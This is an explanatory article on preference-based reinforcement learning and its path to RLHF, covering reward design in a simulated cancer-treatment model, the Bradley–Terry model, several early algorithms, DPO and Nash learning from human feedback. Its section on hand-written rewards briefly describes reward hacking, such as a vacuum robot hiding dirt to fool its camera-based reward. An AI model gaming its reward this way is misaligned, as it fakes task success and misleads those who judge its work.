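# Preference-based reinforcement learning and how it led to RLHF

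## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and why replace rewards with comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards for what it does, and somebody has to write the rule that produces them. In PbRL, someone compares two attempts and picks the better one, so no such rule is needed. The field took shape in 2011, mostly in France and Germany. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a related, better-known term that came later. It refers to training an agent or a language model on human judgements, usually by fitting a model that scores behaviour and then training the agent to score highly.

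A simulated cancer treatment illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) presents a simple model of chemotherapy in which a virtual patient receives a new dose every month for six months. The agent is the program that sets the dose. The state is what the agent observes at the start of a month, here the size of the tumour and the toxicity the patient has built up. The action is the dose, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, here one patient's six months. Each action brings a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

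The agent learns what to aim for only from its rewards, so the rewards have to reflect everything the designers care about. Zhao's group gave −60 for a patient's death, +15 for a cure, and 5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes in health and tumour size. They chose −60 because survival is the main thing most late-stage trials measure. That justifies a large penalty, but not 60 in particular. With these rewards, four cure bonuses offset the penalty for one death, whereas with a penalty of −150 it would have taken ten.

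In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) used this reward function as their main example of an arbitrary reward. By their count it needed four thresholds and eight scores, and they report that Zhao's group had itself noticed how strongly these numbers influenced the results. Zhao's group made a slightly weaker claim in its closing discussion, saying that the effect of changing the numbers was unclear and needed further study. Even that uncertainty is a problem when the output is a dosing schedule.

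### Four troubles with hand-written rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), the standard account of the field, identifies four problems that make rewards hard to write.

One problem with numerical rewards is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the intended task. The survey gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it may learn to cover the dirt up. Another problem is reward shaping. A reward that arrives only at the goal gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The same numbers then have to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it. This balance is hard to get right, and the learned behaviour can be very sensitive to the values chosen.

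The agent must also avoid some outcomes, such as the patient's death, no matter what. The right reward for these would be minus infinity, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer picks a finite one, which is where a number like −60 comes from. Finally, many tasks have several goals. Combining tumour size and toxicity into one reward requires knowing how much added toxicity a given reduction in tumour size justifies, and often nobody knows. The designer ends up trying different weightings until the resulting policy looks right.

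Comparisons help with these problems to very different degrees. They do most for the trade-offs: a doctor can look at two courses of treatment and prefer one without ever stating how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. They also help with shaping, since an expert can prefer the run that got closer to the goal even when neither run reached it. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever does the comparing, specialist or lay person.)

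Infinite penalties are harder to handle, because a comparison records that death is worse than survival but not how much worse. Wirth and colleagues therefore list risk-averse learning among the things PbRL could not yet do. They suggest giving extra weight to comparisons that involve dangerous trajectories, whereas existing methods weighted all comparisons equally.

The survey rightly does not list reward hacking among the problems that preferences remove. An expert in the room would mark down the vacuum cleaner that hides dirt, but an expert watching through the robot's camera would probably be fooled. If a method turns the comparisons into a score and maximises it, the agent again has a number to exploit. The RLHF chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has a section on reward hacking.

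### The formal setting

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next that depend only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues take out the reward function and put a preference relation in its place. Their Markov decision process with preferences has six parts,

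$$(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho).$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $\delta(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new part is $\rho$. For two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ is the probability that the expert prefers the first. It is a probability because experts make mistakes and may answer the same question differently on another day. The agent never sees $\rho$ itself. It sees only a finite list of $N$ verdicts drawn from it:

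$$\zeta = \{\tau_{i1} \succ \tau_{i2}\}_{i=1\ldots N}.$$

The aim is a policy $\pi$ that tends to produce the preferred trajectories and tends not to produce the ones they beat. The probability that a policy generates a given trajectory is

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and the only factor the agent controls is $\pi$. It would be natural to demand just that $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1) > \Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$ whenever the expert prefers $\tau_1$, but a policy could meet that demand by a hair's breadth and still behave badly half the time. So the survey's objective for a single verdict is to make the difference between the two probabilities as large as possible. With many verdicts, some of which may contradict each other, the objective becomes a weighted sum of the losses on each.

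Most methods also assume that the expert can rank any two trajectories. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not want to assume this, and their version of the cancer problem shows why. A course of treatment that the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies, and two fatal courses are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one course counts as at least as good as the other only if its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both no worse. Under a rule like this, there may be no single best policy, only a set in which no policy beats another. This avoids having to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, but somebody still has to choose a policy from the set.

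### What the expert compares

So far the expert has compared whole trajectories, but an expert can also compare single actions or single states. Chess annotators have provided both kinds of preference for decades. They mark moves on a scale from "??" (a blunder) to "!!" (an excellent move), which gives action preferences when the moves are alternatives in the same position. They also mark positions on a scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, which gives state preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the two are not interchangeable, because a brilliant move may be the only one that prevents defeat and still leave a poor position.

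Action preferences are hard to give because the expert has to predict what will follow each action, but they leave the algorithm little to do. If the preferences account for long-term consequences, the agent can simply choose the preferred action in each state, and the remaining difficulty is generalising to states that nobody has judged. If they account only for immediate effects, they are much less useful, because the agent can't weigh a small gain in one state against a small loss in another.

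State preferences are slightly easier to give because the expert does not have to compare the available actions, but they still require a guess about what will follow. They also relate different parts of the task to each other, which action preferences cannot do. However, the algorithm needs information about which actions lead to which states before it can turn state preferences into a policy.

With trajectory preferences, the expert only has to compare observed behavior, such as one robot arm moving smoothly to the target and another jerking about. Wirth and colleagues consider these preferences the least demanding kind for the expert, and they are the most widely used. But the algorithm must then work out which states or actions account for the expert's preference, which is called the credit assignment problem. This is harder when the two trajectories begin in different states, because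 the preferred trajectory may just have had the easier start. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle that case.

Formally, trajectory preferences are also the most general kind. A preference between two actions is a preference between two one-step trajectories that share their first state, so a theory of trajectory preferences covers all three kinds.

### The Bradley–Terry model

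To learn from noisy verdicts, a method needs some assumption about the noise. The usual one today is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It assumes that each option has a score $U$, and that the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\tau_1)-U(\tau_2))}}.$$

If two trajectories have scores of 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and the expert prefers the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 3 the expert prefers the higher-scoring trajectory about 95% of the time. Under this model, mistakes happen mostly on close calls, which seems about right for people. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. That doesn't matter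 if the scores are only used to choose between trajectories of the same length.

The assumption is strong. If an expert prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that the expert prefers A to C 88% of the time, whatever A, B and C are. It cannot represent an expert with circular preferences. It also cannot represent two options as incomparable, since 50% means that they are equally good.

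RLHF uses the same formula to compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two trajectories, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes the model as typical of "classical" PbRL, but the classical works it cites date from 2017 and 2021. In the survey's comparison of loss functions, only the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, which brought deep neural networks into the field, uses the plain logistic form. Earlier groups mostly used other penalties for scores that disagreed with the expert.

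### Judging instead of demonstrating

Researchers had tried to do without hand-written rewards before PbRL. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the performance. This works well for tasks such as driving, which many people can demonstrate.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) began with swarms of small robots, for which learning from demonstrations works badly. It is hard for a person to act from the position of one robot, with only its few infrared sensors. The person also usually doesn't know what a single robot should do to achieve the swarm's goal, just as it is hard to say how one ant should behave so that the colony gets fed. But the person can watch two attempts and tell which came closer to the goal. The expert also sees only trajectories that the robot has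 actually carried out, whereas a human demonstration may call for movements that the robot cannot make.

Demonstrations also limit how well an agent can perform. In inverse reinforcement learning, all the trajectories come from the expert. Wirth and colleagues note that the algorithm therefore cannot get feedback on anything new or improve on what the expert showed it. A PbRL agent produces its own attempts, so it may become better at the task than the person judging it.

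Learning from preferences overlaps with learning from demonstrations. A demonstration can be read as an implicit preference for the demonstrated trajectory over all others, and *Preference Elicitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) recasts the whole inverse reinforcement learning problem in terms of preferences. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration provides an entire trajectory. Akrour and colleagues thought a practical method would have to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, and much of the later work on PbRL is about learning as much as possible from each one. Wirth and colleagues suggest combining the two sources, using demonstrations for a first estimate of what the expert wants and comparisons to refine it.

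### Where the field came from

Two papers at the same conference, ECML PKDD in Athens in September 2011, gave PbRL its start. They approached it from opposite directions.

The paper by Akrour and colleagues came from a group at CNRS, INRIA and Université Paris-Sud. Sebag (2013), in the talk *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, presented the work in the context of Symbrion, a swarm-robotics project that ran from 2008 to 2013. The computation needed to simulate a swarm increases quickly as the swarm grows, and manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulation inaccurate anyway. The group therefore wanted robots to learn without a simulator, from an expert who watched them and ranked what they did.

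In the other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues sought a wider use for their own field, preference learning. This branch of machine learning trains predictors on comparisons instead of target values, and they presented the paper as a first step towards joining it to reinforcement learning. In the longer journal version, they explain the appeal with an example from robot soccer, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

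Neither group was strictly first, since the survey includes work from 2010 by Zucker and colleagues, who used preferences between states to teach a robot to move over rough terrain. But the idea became a research programme in Athens, and others soon joined in. At Oregon State University, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare short snippets of behaviour that start from the same state, reasoning that these are easier to judge than complete runs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014), including Cheng and Hüllermeier, developed an evolutionary method that compares whole candidate policies through sample runs. In robotics, Jain and colleagues taught a simulated arm to move household objects without spilling or breaking anything, and Kupcsik and colleagues taught a real arm to hand a bottle to a person.

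The two founding groups also became linked through Akrour. He finished a doctorate with Sebag and Schoenauer in 2014 and then spent more than six years at Darmstadt, according to his *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024). During that time, he co-wrote the 2017 survey with Wirth and Fürnkranz.

### Three things to learn from a comparison

Researchers took a while to settle on a way to classify preference-based methods. In a preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) complained that there was no common definition of a preference. They sorted the existing methods into two classes, according to whether a method gives policies a numerical value or only ranks them. The 2017 survey divides the methods into three classes, according to what the algorithm learns from the expert's preferences.

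The agent can learn a policy directly from the expert's preferences. In the cancer problem, that would mean searching for a dosing rule whose results agree with those preferences, without learning an intermediate model. The agent can instead learn a preference model, which predicts which of two options the expert would prefer. Such a model might predict that a dose of 0.7 is better than a dose of 0.4 for a patient in a given state, without estimating how good either dose is. The agent then chooses the dose that is preferred in the most comparisons. A third option is to learn a utility function, which gives every trajectory, state or action a numerical score that explains the expert's preferences. The agent can then maximise the score much as it would a reward, and can evaluate new trajectories without going back to the expert.

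Learning a utility function brings back the numbers that the field had set out to avoid, but the algorithm infers them, so nobody has to make them up. Eleven of the fifteen entries in the survey's overview of algorithms take this approach, while two learn a policy and two learn a preference model.

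## How can an agent learn from comparisons without scoring behaviour?

An agent that learns a policy directly needs a way to tell which policies fit the expert's preferences. Wirth and colleagues found two approaches in the literature. Wilson's group looked for policies whose behaviour resembles the trajectories the expert preferred, while Busa-Fekete's group compared whole policies with each other.

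### Looking for the policy the expert has in mind

Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like it. The agent doesn't know the target, so it keeps a probability distribution over candidates. Each candidate is a list of parameters, with 12 for balancing a pole on a cart and 100 for keeping a bicycle upright. At first, candidates with small parameter values are more probable. Each comparison the expert makes then raises the probability of some candidates and lowers that of others.

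Suppose the expert prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. For a candidate policy $\theta$, the algorithm simulates runs from the same starting state and measures how far they lie, on average, from each of the two trajectories. The distance $d$ adds up the differences in state and action at every step. If $\theta$ were the target, the expert would give this answer with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta)-d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

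where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how often the expert errs on close calls. Take $\sigma = 1$ and a candidate whose runs lie at distance 2 from $\tau_1$ and 3 from $\tau_2$. It gives the expert's answer a probability of $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. A candidate with the distances swapped gives it 16%. If both were equally probable before, the candidate closer to $\tau_1$ is now about five times as probable as its rival. No exact formula exists for the resulting distribution, so the algorithm draws samples from it and adopts the most probable one as its policy.

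Wilson's group proposed two rules for choosing queries, meaning requests to compare two trajectories. Under "query by disagreement", the algorithm picks a starting state and draws two policies from the current distribution. If they behave differently enough from that state, it shows the expert one run of each. If not, it tries another state. Under "expected belief change", the algorithm generates a set of possible queries, works out how much each of the two possible answers would alter the distribution, and asks the query with the largest expected change. This takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

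The group compared both rules with random queries on four standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many policies for this task behave almost identically, so random pairs taught the agent little. Careful selection also helped a lot in pole balancing, but it hardly mattered for the bicycle. It also made little difference for the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, because 25 random queries were already enough.

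The answers came from a simulated expert, a program standing in for a person. It had access to a good hand-designed policy and judged trajectories with the same distance measure that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore showed that the method works when its model of the expert is right, but they did not test it with a person who judges similarity differently. This is a serious gap because someone has to choose the distance measure by hand. A robot that passes a table on the left may do as well as one that passes it on the right, yet their trajectories are far apart. Wirth and colleagues point out that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of domain knowledge, and that the plain Euclidean distance used here is hard to apply when states have many dimensions.

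### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete and colleagues needed no distance measure. They started from evolution strategies, which keep a population of candidate policies, select the best and generate new candidates from them. These strategies need only a ranking of the candidates. Existing versions ranked them by average reward, but the group ranked them with a race based on comparisons.

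One policy beats another if its runs are more likely to win a comparison than to lose one. To estimate this, the algorithm runs both policies several times, compares every run of one with every run of the other, and puts a confidence interval around the share of wins. After 100 runs of each policy, a 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way, so a 65% share of wins would be enough to show that one policy is better, but 60% would not. The real intervals are wider because they have to hold for many pairs at once. The algorithm drops a policy once the intervals show that it can't finish among the best, and selects a policy once they show that it will. It continues sampling for undecided pairs. In the group's medical experiments, each generation had seven candidates, three of which were selected to produce the next.

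Policies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the algorithm ranks each one by how many rivals it beats. With high probability, this puts the "Smith set" on top, which is the smallest set of policies that each beat every policy outside it. The researchers also proved that, under some continuity conditions, a randomised policy that no other policy beats always exists. They did this by treating the choice of policy as a two-player game, where the unbeaten policy is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that neither player gains by abandoning.

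In a synthetic task of picking the best five of ten random distributions, the basic race used fewer samples than a standard race with access to the numerical values. It was about as accurate or better in most cases. In the simulated cancer treatment, the group trained each method on up to 10,000 treatments and tested it on 300 virtual patients. SARSA, a standard reward-based algorithm, learned fastest. One difficulty was that two fatal treatments cannot be compared, so if 80% of patients die, at least 64% of pairs give no information about which treatment is better.

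When the group changed the simulation so that more patients lived, the preference-based methods had higher survival rates than all the others but earned no more reward than fixed or random doses. The group concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. This supports the complaint that the −60 for a death was arbitrary, although the preference-based methods should be expected to do well on survival because the comparison rule put it first.

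The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Ten runs of each policy give 100 comparisons per pair, and seven candidates form 21 pairs, so one generation could take 2,100. That is too many for a person to make, though a program could. The algorithm can't reuse the comparisons either, since the next generation has new policies and new runs. Busa-Fekete's group suggested training a model to imitate the expert and make some of the comparisons.

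### Letting classifiers vote on actions

With preference-based policy iteration, Fürnkranz and colleagues learn a preference model that compares actions instead of policies. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try every available action, follow the current policy afterwards, and repeat this several times.
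3. Compare the outcomes for each pair of actions. If one action does significantly better, record that it is preferred in that state.
4. Train one classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state.
5. Let the classifiers vote. The action with the most votes in each state becomes the new policy's choice.

The steps have to be repeated because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next, which changes with the policy.

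Each classifier's vote is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for a certain patient, the votes are 0.6 for a low dose over a medium one, 0.9 for medium over high, and 0.6 for high over low. The low dose gets 0.6 from its comparison with the medium dose and 0.4 from its comparison with the high dose, for a total of 1.0. The medium dose gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and the high dose gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The agent gives the medium dose because it has the highest total, even though the predictions are circular.

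The group's first case study asked whether preferences are useful even where rewards exist. The tasks were Mountain Car and balancing a pendulum, with 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions, and the program derived its preferences from the usual rewards. For each setting, the researchers ran 75 parameter combinations ten times. The baseline was an earlier form of policy iteration that learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. With many similar actions, that seldom happens:

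| Task | Actions | States the baseline could use | States the preference method could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the baseline's best success rate fell, while the preference method's stayed about the same. Comparisons between suboptimal actions, such as the fourth-best and the seventh-best, were useful.

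The second case study used the cancer simulation, with 1,000 virtual patients for training and four possible doses. For each pair of doses, the program compared ten pairs of treatments and recorded a preference if a simple statistical test found a clear majority. On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing. It also achieved a combination of tumour size and toxicity that no random mixture of the fixed doses could match. But these are weak baselines, and the study did not include a policy trained on Zhao's rewards. No human expert took part in either study.

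The number of classifiers also limits the method, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. Four actions need six classifiers, and 17 need 136.

### When neither outcome is better

Fürnkranz's group avoided a single score because some outcomes can't be compared. For example, treatment B may result in a small tumour but high toxicity, and treatment C in a large tumour but low toxicity. If B and C had equal scores, a slightly less toxic version of B would score higher than C, but a doctor who couldn't choose between B and C may still be unable to choose between that version and C.

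Without scores, there is no average outcome by which to compare policies. The group turned to stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. In their example, A is the worst of four outcomes, D is the best, and B and C lie between them and are incomparable. Policy $P$ leads to A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. For policy $P'$ they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. "At least B" means B or D, since C is not comparable with B:

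| Chance of | $P$ | $P'$ |
|---|---|---|
| at least A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| at least B | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| at least C | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| at least D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

$P$ never has the lower probability, so it dominates $P'$, and showing this doesn't require ranking B against C. But a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 would reach at least B more often than $P$ (0.8 against 0.7) and at least C less often (0.2 against 0.7), so neither that policy nor $P$ dominates the other.

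The algorithm the group ran makes less allowance for incomparability than this theory does. It counted which dose won more comparisons instead of testing for dominance, and the final vote ranked all the doses from best to worst. Busa-Fekete's group counted an incomparable pair as half a win for each side.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some methods for training language models also do without a separate score. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual objective of RLHF. In RLHF, the language model is the policy $\pi$, and training maximises a learned reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for any given reward is

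$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The probability of each human preference then depends only on the policy, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust the policy to fit the preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other still gives the human's choice a probability of only 53%, so training will push the two answers' probabilities further apart.

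In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as advantages of DPO.

Like Wilson's method, DPO fits a policy directly to comparisons, and the policy determines how probable each of the expert's answers should be. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a hand-chosen distance, which removes the main weakness of Wilson's method. But it produces one policy instead of a distribution over policies, and it normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has no equivalent of Wilson's rules for choosing queries.

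Both methods still involve scores to some extent. Rafailov's group stresses that every DPO policy implies a reward function, and in Wilson's model a trajectory's closeness to the target policy works like a score, so neither method can represent circular preferences.

DPO's similarity to Wilson's method doesn't show that DPO was derived from it. Rafailov and colleagues describe PbRL as a field whose methods generally estimate a scoring function first and then optimise it, and they present DPO as a departure from that approach. Their description fits most of the field, but not Wilson's method.

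### Preferences as a game

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a preference model without a reward. They train a network to read a prompt and two answers and predict which answer people prefer. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, which is again a Nash equilibrium.

They illustrate the advantage with three groups of people and three answers. Each group strongly prefers one answer to another and is otherwise indifferent. If the groups are equally large, the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each with a probability of two thirds. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. A reward model would rate all three equally, and if one group were slightly smaller, maximising the reward would mean always giving the same answer.

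Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, approach the equilibrium through self-play. In each round, the current model writes eight answers to every prompt, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons finds the best and the worst. Training then raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a fixed step, while keeping the model close to both its previous and its original version. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 16.0% to 42.6%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge during training, it reached 37.6%. The gap suggests that general preferences help, but the two judges were separately trained networks, so other differences between them may have contributed. AI models, not people, made both the training comparisons and the benchmark judgements.

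This is close to Fürnkranz's approach, but it uses one network that reads both options instead of a classifier for every pair. The resulting policies can be quite different, because voting in effect measures how well each action does against the others with equal weight, whereas the Nash approach lets the opponent choose which actions to play. In the example of the three doses, voting chose the medium dose, but an opponent who always picked the low dose would beat it 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives the low dose two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time.

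The preference model can represent circular preferences, but it still cannot represent two answers as incomparable, because it assumes that the probabilities of preferring one or the other add up to one. The language-model versions also treat a whole answer as a single action, so they avoid the long sequences of decisions that made policy iteration necessary.

Munos and colleagues explicitly place their method within PbRL and cite the 2017 survey and work by Akrour, Cheng, Wilson and Busa-Fekete. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues with first considering this kind of learning problem, although Busa-Fekete's group had proved nine years earlier that such an unbeaten policy exists, without trying to compute it. Zhang and colleagues build on Munos, DPO and the theory of learning in games, but their review of related work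 leaves out the earlier PbRL papers.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game approach to diffusion models, which generate images. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), Nan, Li and colleagues prove that standard self-play may explore too little, with losses that can grow exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens. They make the model deliberately seek out informative comparisons, much as Wilson's group did with its query rules in 2012.

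## How are comparisons turned into a score, and which comparisons are worth asking for?

Most PbRL methods score behaviour with a learned utility function. Wirth and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop:

1. The agent acts, producing trajectories with its current policy.
2. It picks two trajectories and asks the expert which is better.
3. It fits a utility function to all the answers so far.
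4. It changes its policy to score higher on this function, then starts again.

Maximising an estimate is risky because the estimate at first rests on a handful of answers. It also changes with each new answer, so the agent's objective changes during training. The survey therefore uses the term "utility function" for the estimate and reserves "reward" for something fixed.

### Scoring a robot by what it senses

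The method that Akrour and colleagues presented in 2011 contains the whole loop. A small neural network with 121 weights controlled their simulated robot, which had eight infrared sensors and two motors. To learn a score, the group first had to describe each trajectory as a list of numbers. They couldn't use the network's weights, because a tiny change in one can make the robot turn left instead of right at a wall and so change everything that follows. They also couldn't use the distance to the goal, because that isn't available to a robot working without a simulator.

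The group described each trajectory using the robot's own sensor log. At every time step, the program compares the current sensor and motor values with the clusters it has found so far, and starts a new cluster if the values are too far from all the existing ones. A trajectory's description is the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. For example, if there were three clusters that happened to correspond to open space, walls and corners, a robot that spent 60% of its time in the open, 30% along walls and 10% in corners would get the description (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The experiments produced up to about 1,000 clusters.

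The utility function multiplies each cluster's share by a weight and adds up the results. A ranking support vector machine finds the weights by minimizing their size plus a penalty for every comparison in which the preferred trajectory doesn't outscore the other by at least 1.

To find a better policy, the program makes seven random variations of the current best network, runs each one and keeps the winner. In the maze experiment, it did this ten times before each demonstration, so there were about 70 runs that the expert didn't see for every one that the expert did. The learned score alone would have kept the robot close to clusters it had already visited, because unvisited clusters have a weight of zero. The group therefore added a bonus for visiting clusters that differed from those in earlier demonstrations. The bonus grew after a successful demonstration and shrank after a failure.

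The robot had to cross a maze in which all places far from a wall looked alike to its short-range sensors. Averaged over 41 runs, it reached the target zone after about 39 demonstrations. It took about 140 when there was no learned score and the expert judged every candidate. In another task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other, and the learned score made this roughly ten times faster. When the group fitted the score to the network's weights instead of the clusters, the speed-up in the maze disappeared.

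These experiments used a simulator and simulated experts, although the group wanted to do without simulators. In the maze, the expert was a program that preferred whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. A person would have had to watch 39 runs of up to 2,000 steps and judge them just as consistently. Preferences also aren't always needed. On a 4 × 4 grid, a search for novelty alone found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, while the preference method took about 30. But in the maze, novelty search did worse than asking the expert about every candidate.

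### Penalising wrong predictions

Fitting a utility function requires a loss, which measures how badly the current weights fit an answer. Suppose a second robot has the description (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the current weights are 2 for open space, 0 for walls and −1 for corners. The first robot scores 1.1 and the second −0.1, a difference of 1.2. If $d$ is the score of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, the hinge loss used in ranking support vector machines and the logistic loss are

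$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, 1-d), \qquad L_{\text{logistic}} = \log(1+e^{-d}).$$

| The expert prefers | $d$ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first robot | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 |
| the second robot | −1.2 | 2.2 | 1.46 |

The hinge loss is zero once the preferred trajectory scores at least 1 higher, so an answer that the weights already fit this well has no effect on them. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which here gives the first robot a 77% chance of being preferred, so the loss is 0.26, the negative logarithm of 0.77. The logistic loss has the practical advantage that the fitted scores also predict how often the expert will disagree with them. Under either loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the score difference, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can shift the weights a lot.

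### Working out which steps mattered

The same pair of robots shows why credit assignment is hard. Both spent 30% of their time along walls, so comparing them gives no information about walls. The difference in score is 0.4 times the weight for open space minus 0.4 times the weight for corners. If the expert prefers the first robot, it may be because they like open space or because they dislike corners. A ranking support vector machine would split the credit evenly, with weights of equal size and opposite sign. Only further comparisons can distinguish between the two explanations.

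What the agent can do with the result depends on the form of the utility function. Some methods score only the trajectory as a whole. Kupcsik's group did this for the robot arm that handed over a bottle. The agent then learns how good a complete run was but not which action helped, so it has to improve by trying out whole policies. The alternative is to give every step its own score and add them up:

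$$U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t).$$

The score for a step has the same form as a reward, so standard reinforcement learning can use it to estimate the score still to come after each action and choose the better action in each state. When the utility function changes, the agent can also rescore all the steps it has already recorded, without running the robot again. The 2011 cluster weights could already be read as scores for single steps, but the search used only the totals.

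This approach assumes that the expert's opinion of a run is the sum of separate opinions about its steps. Someone who wants a patrol robot to visit every room once doesn't judge that way, because a second visit to a room is worth less than the first. The sum works here only if the state includes a record of the rooms already visited. The assumption is still common. *UBP2* (2026), for example, adds up step scores.

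*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) combined step scores with standard reinforcement learning. Its agent learned to balance a pole on a cart after two comparisons, where Wilson's method had needed about 15. In a grid world with 25 states, the agent needed about 30. Nao, a small humanoid robot, learned to reach a target posture after 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states, and after 24 when it had 20.

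The pole result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent started with 33,000 recorded transitions and one of its nine features was centred on the balanced position. It had little left to learn except that this feature was good. For the bicycle, standard reinforcement learning failed to produce a decent policy from the learned score. The group went back to an evolutionary search, which needed 15 comparisons, while Wilson's method needed about 20.

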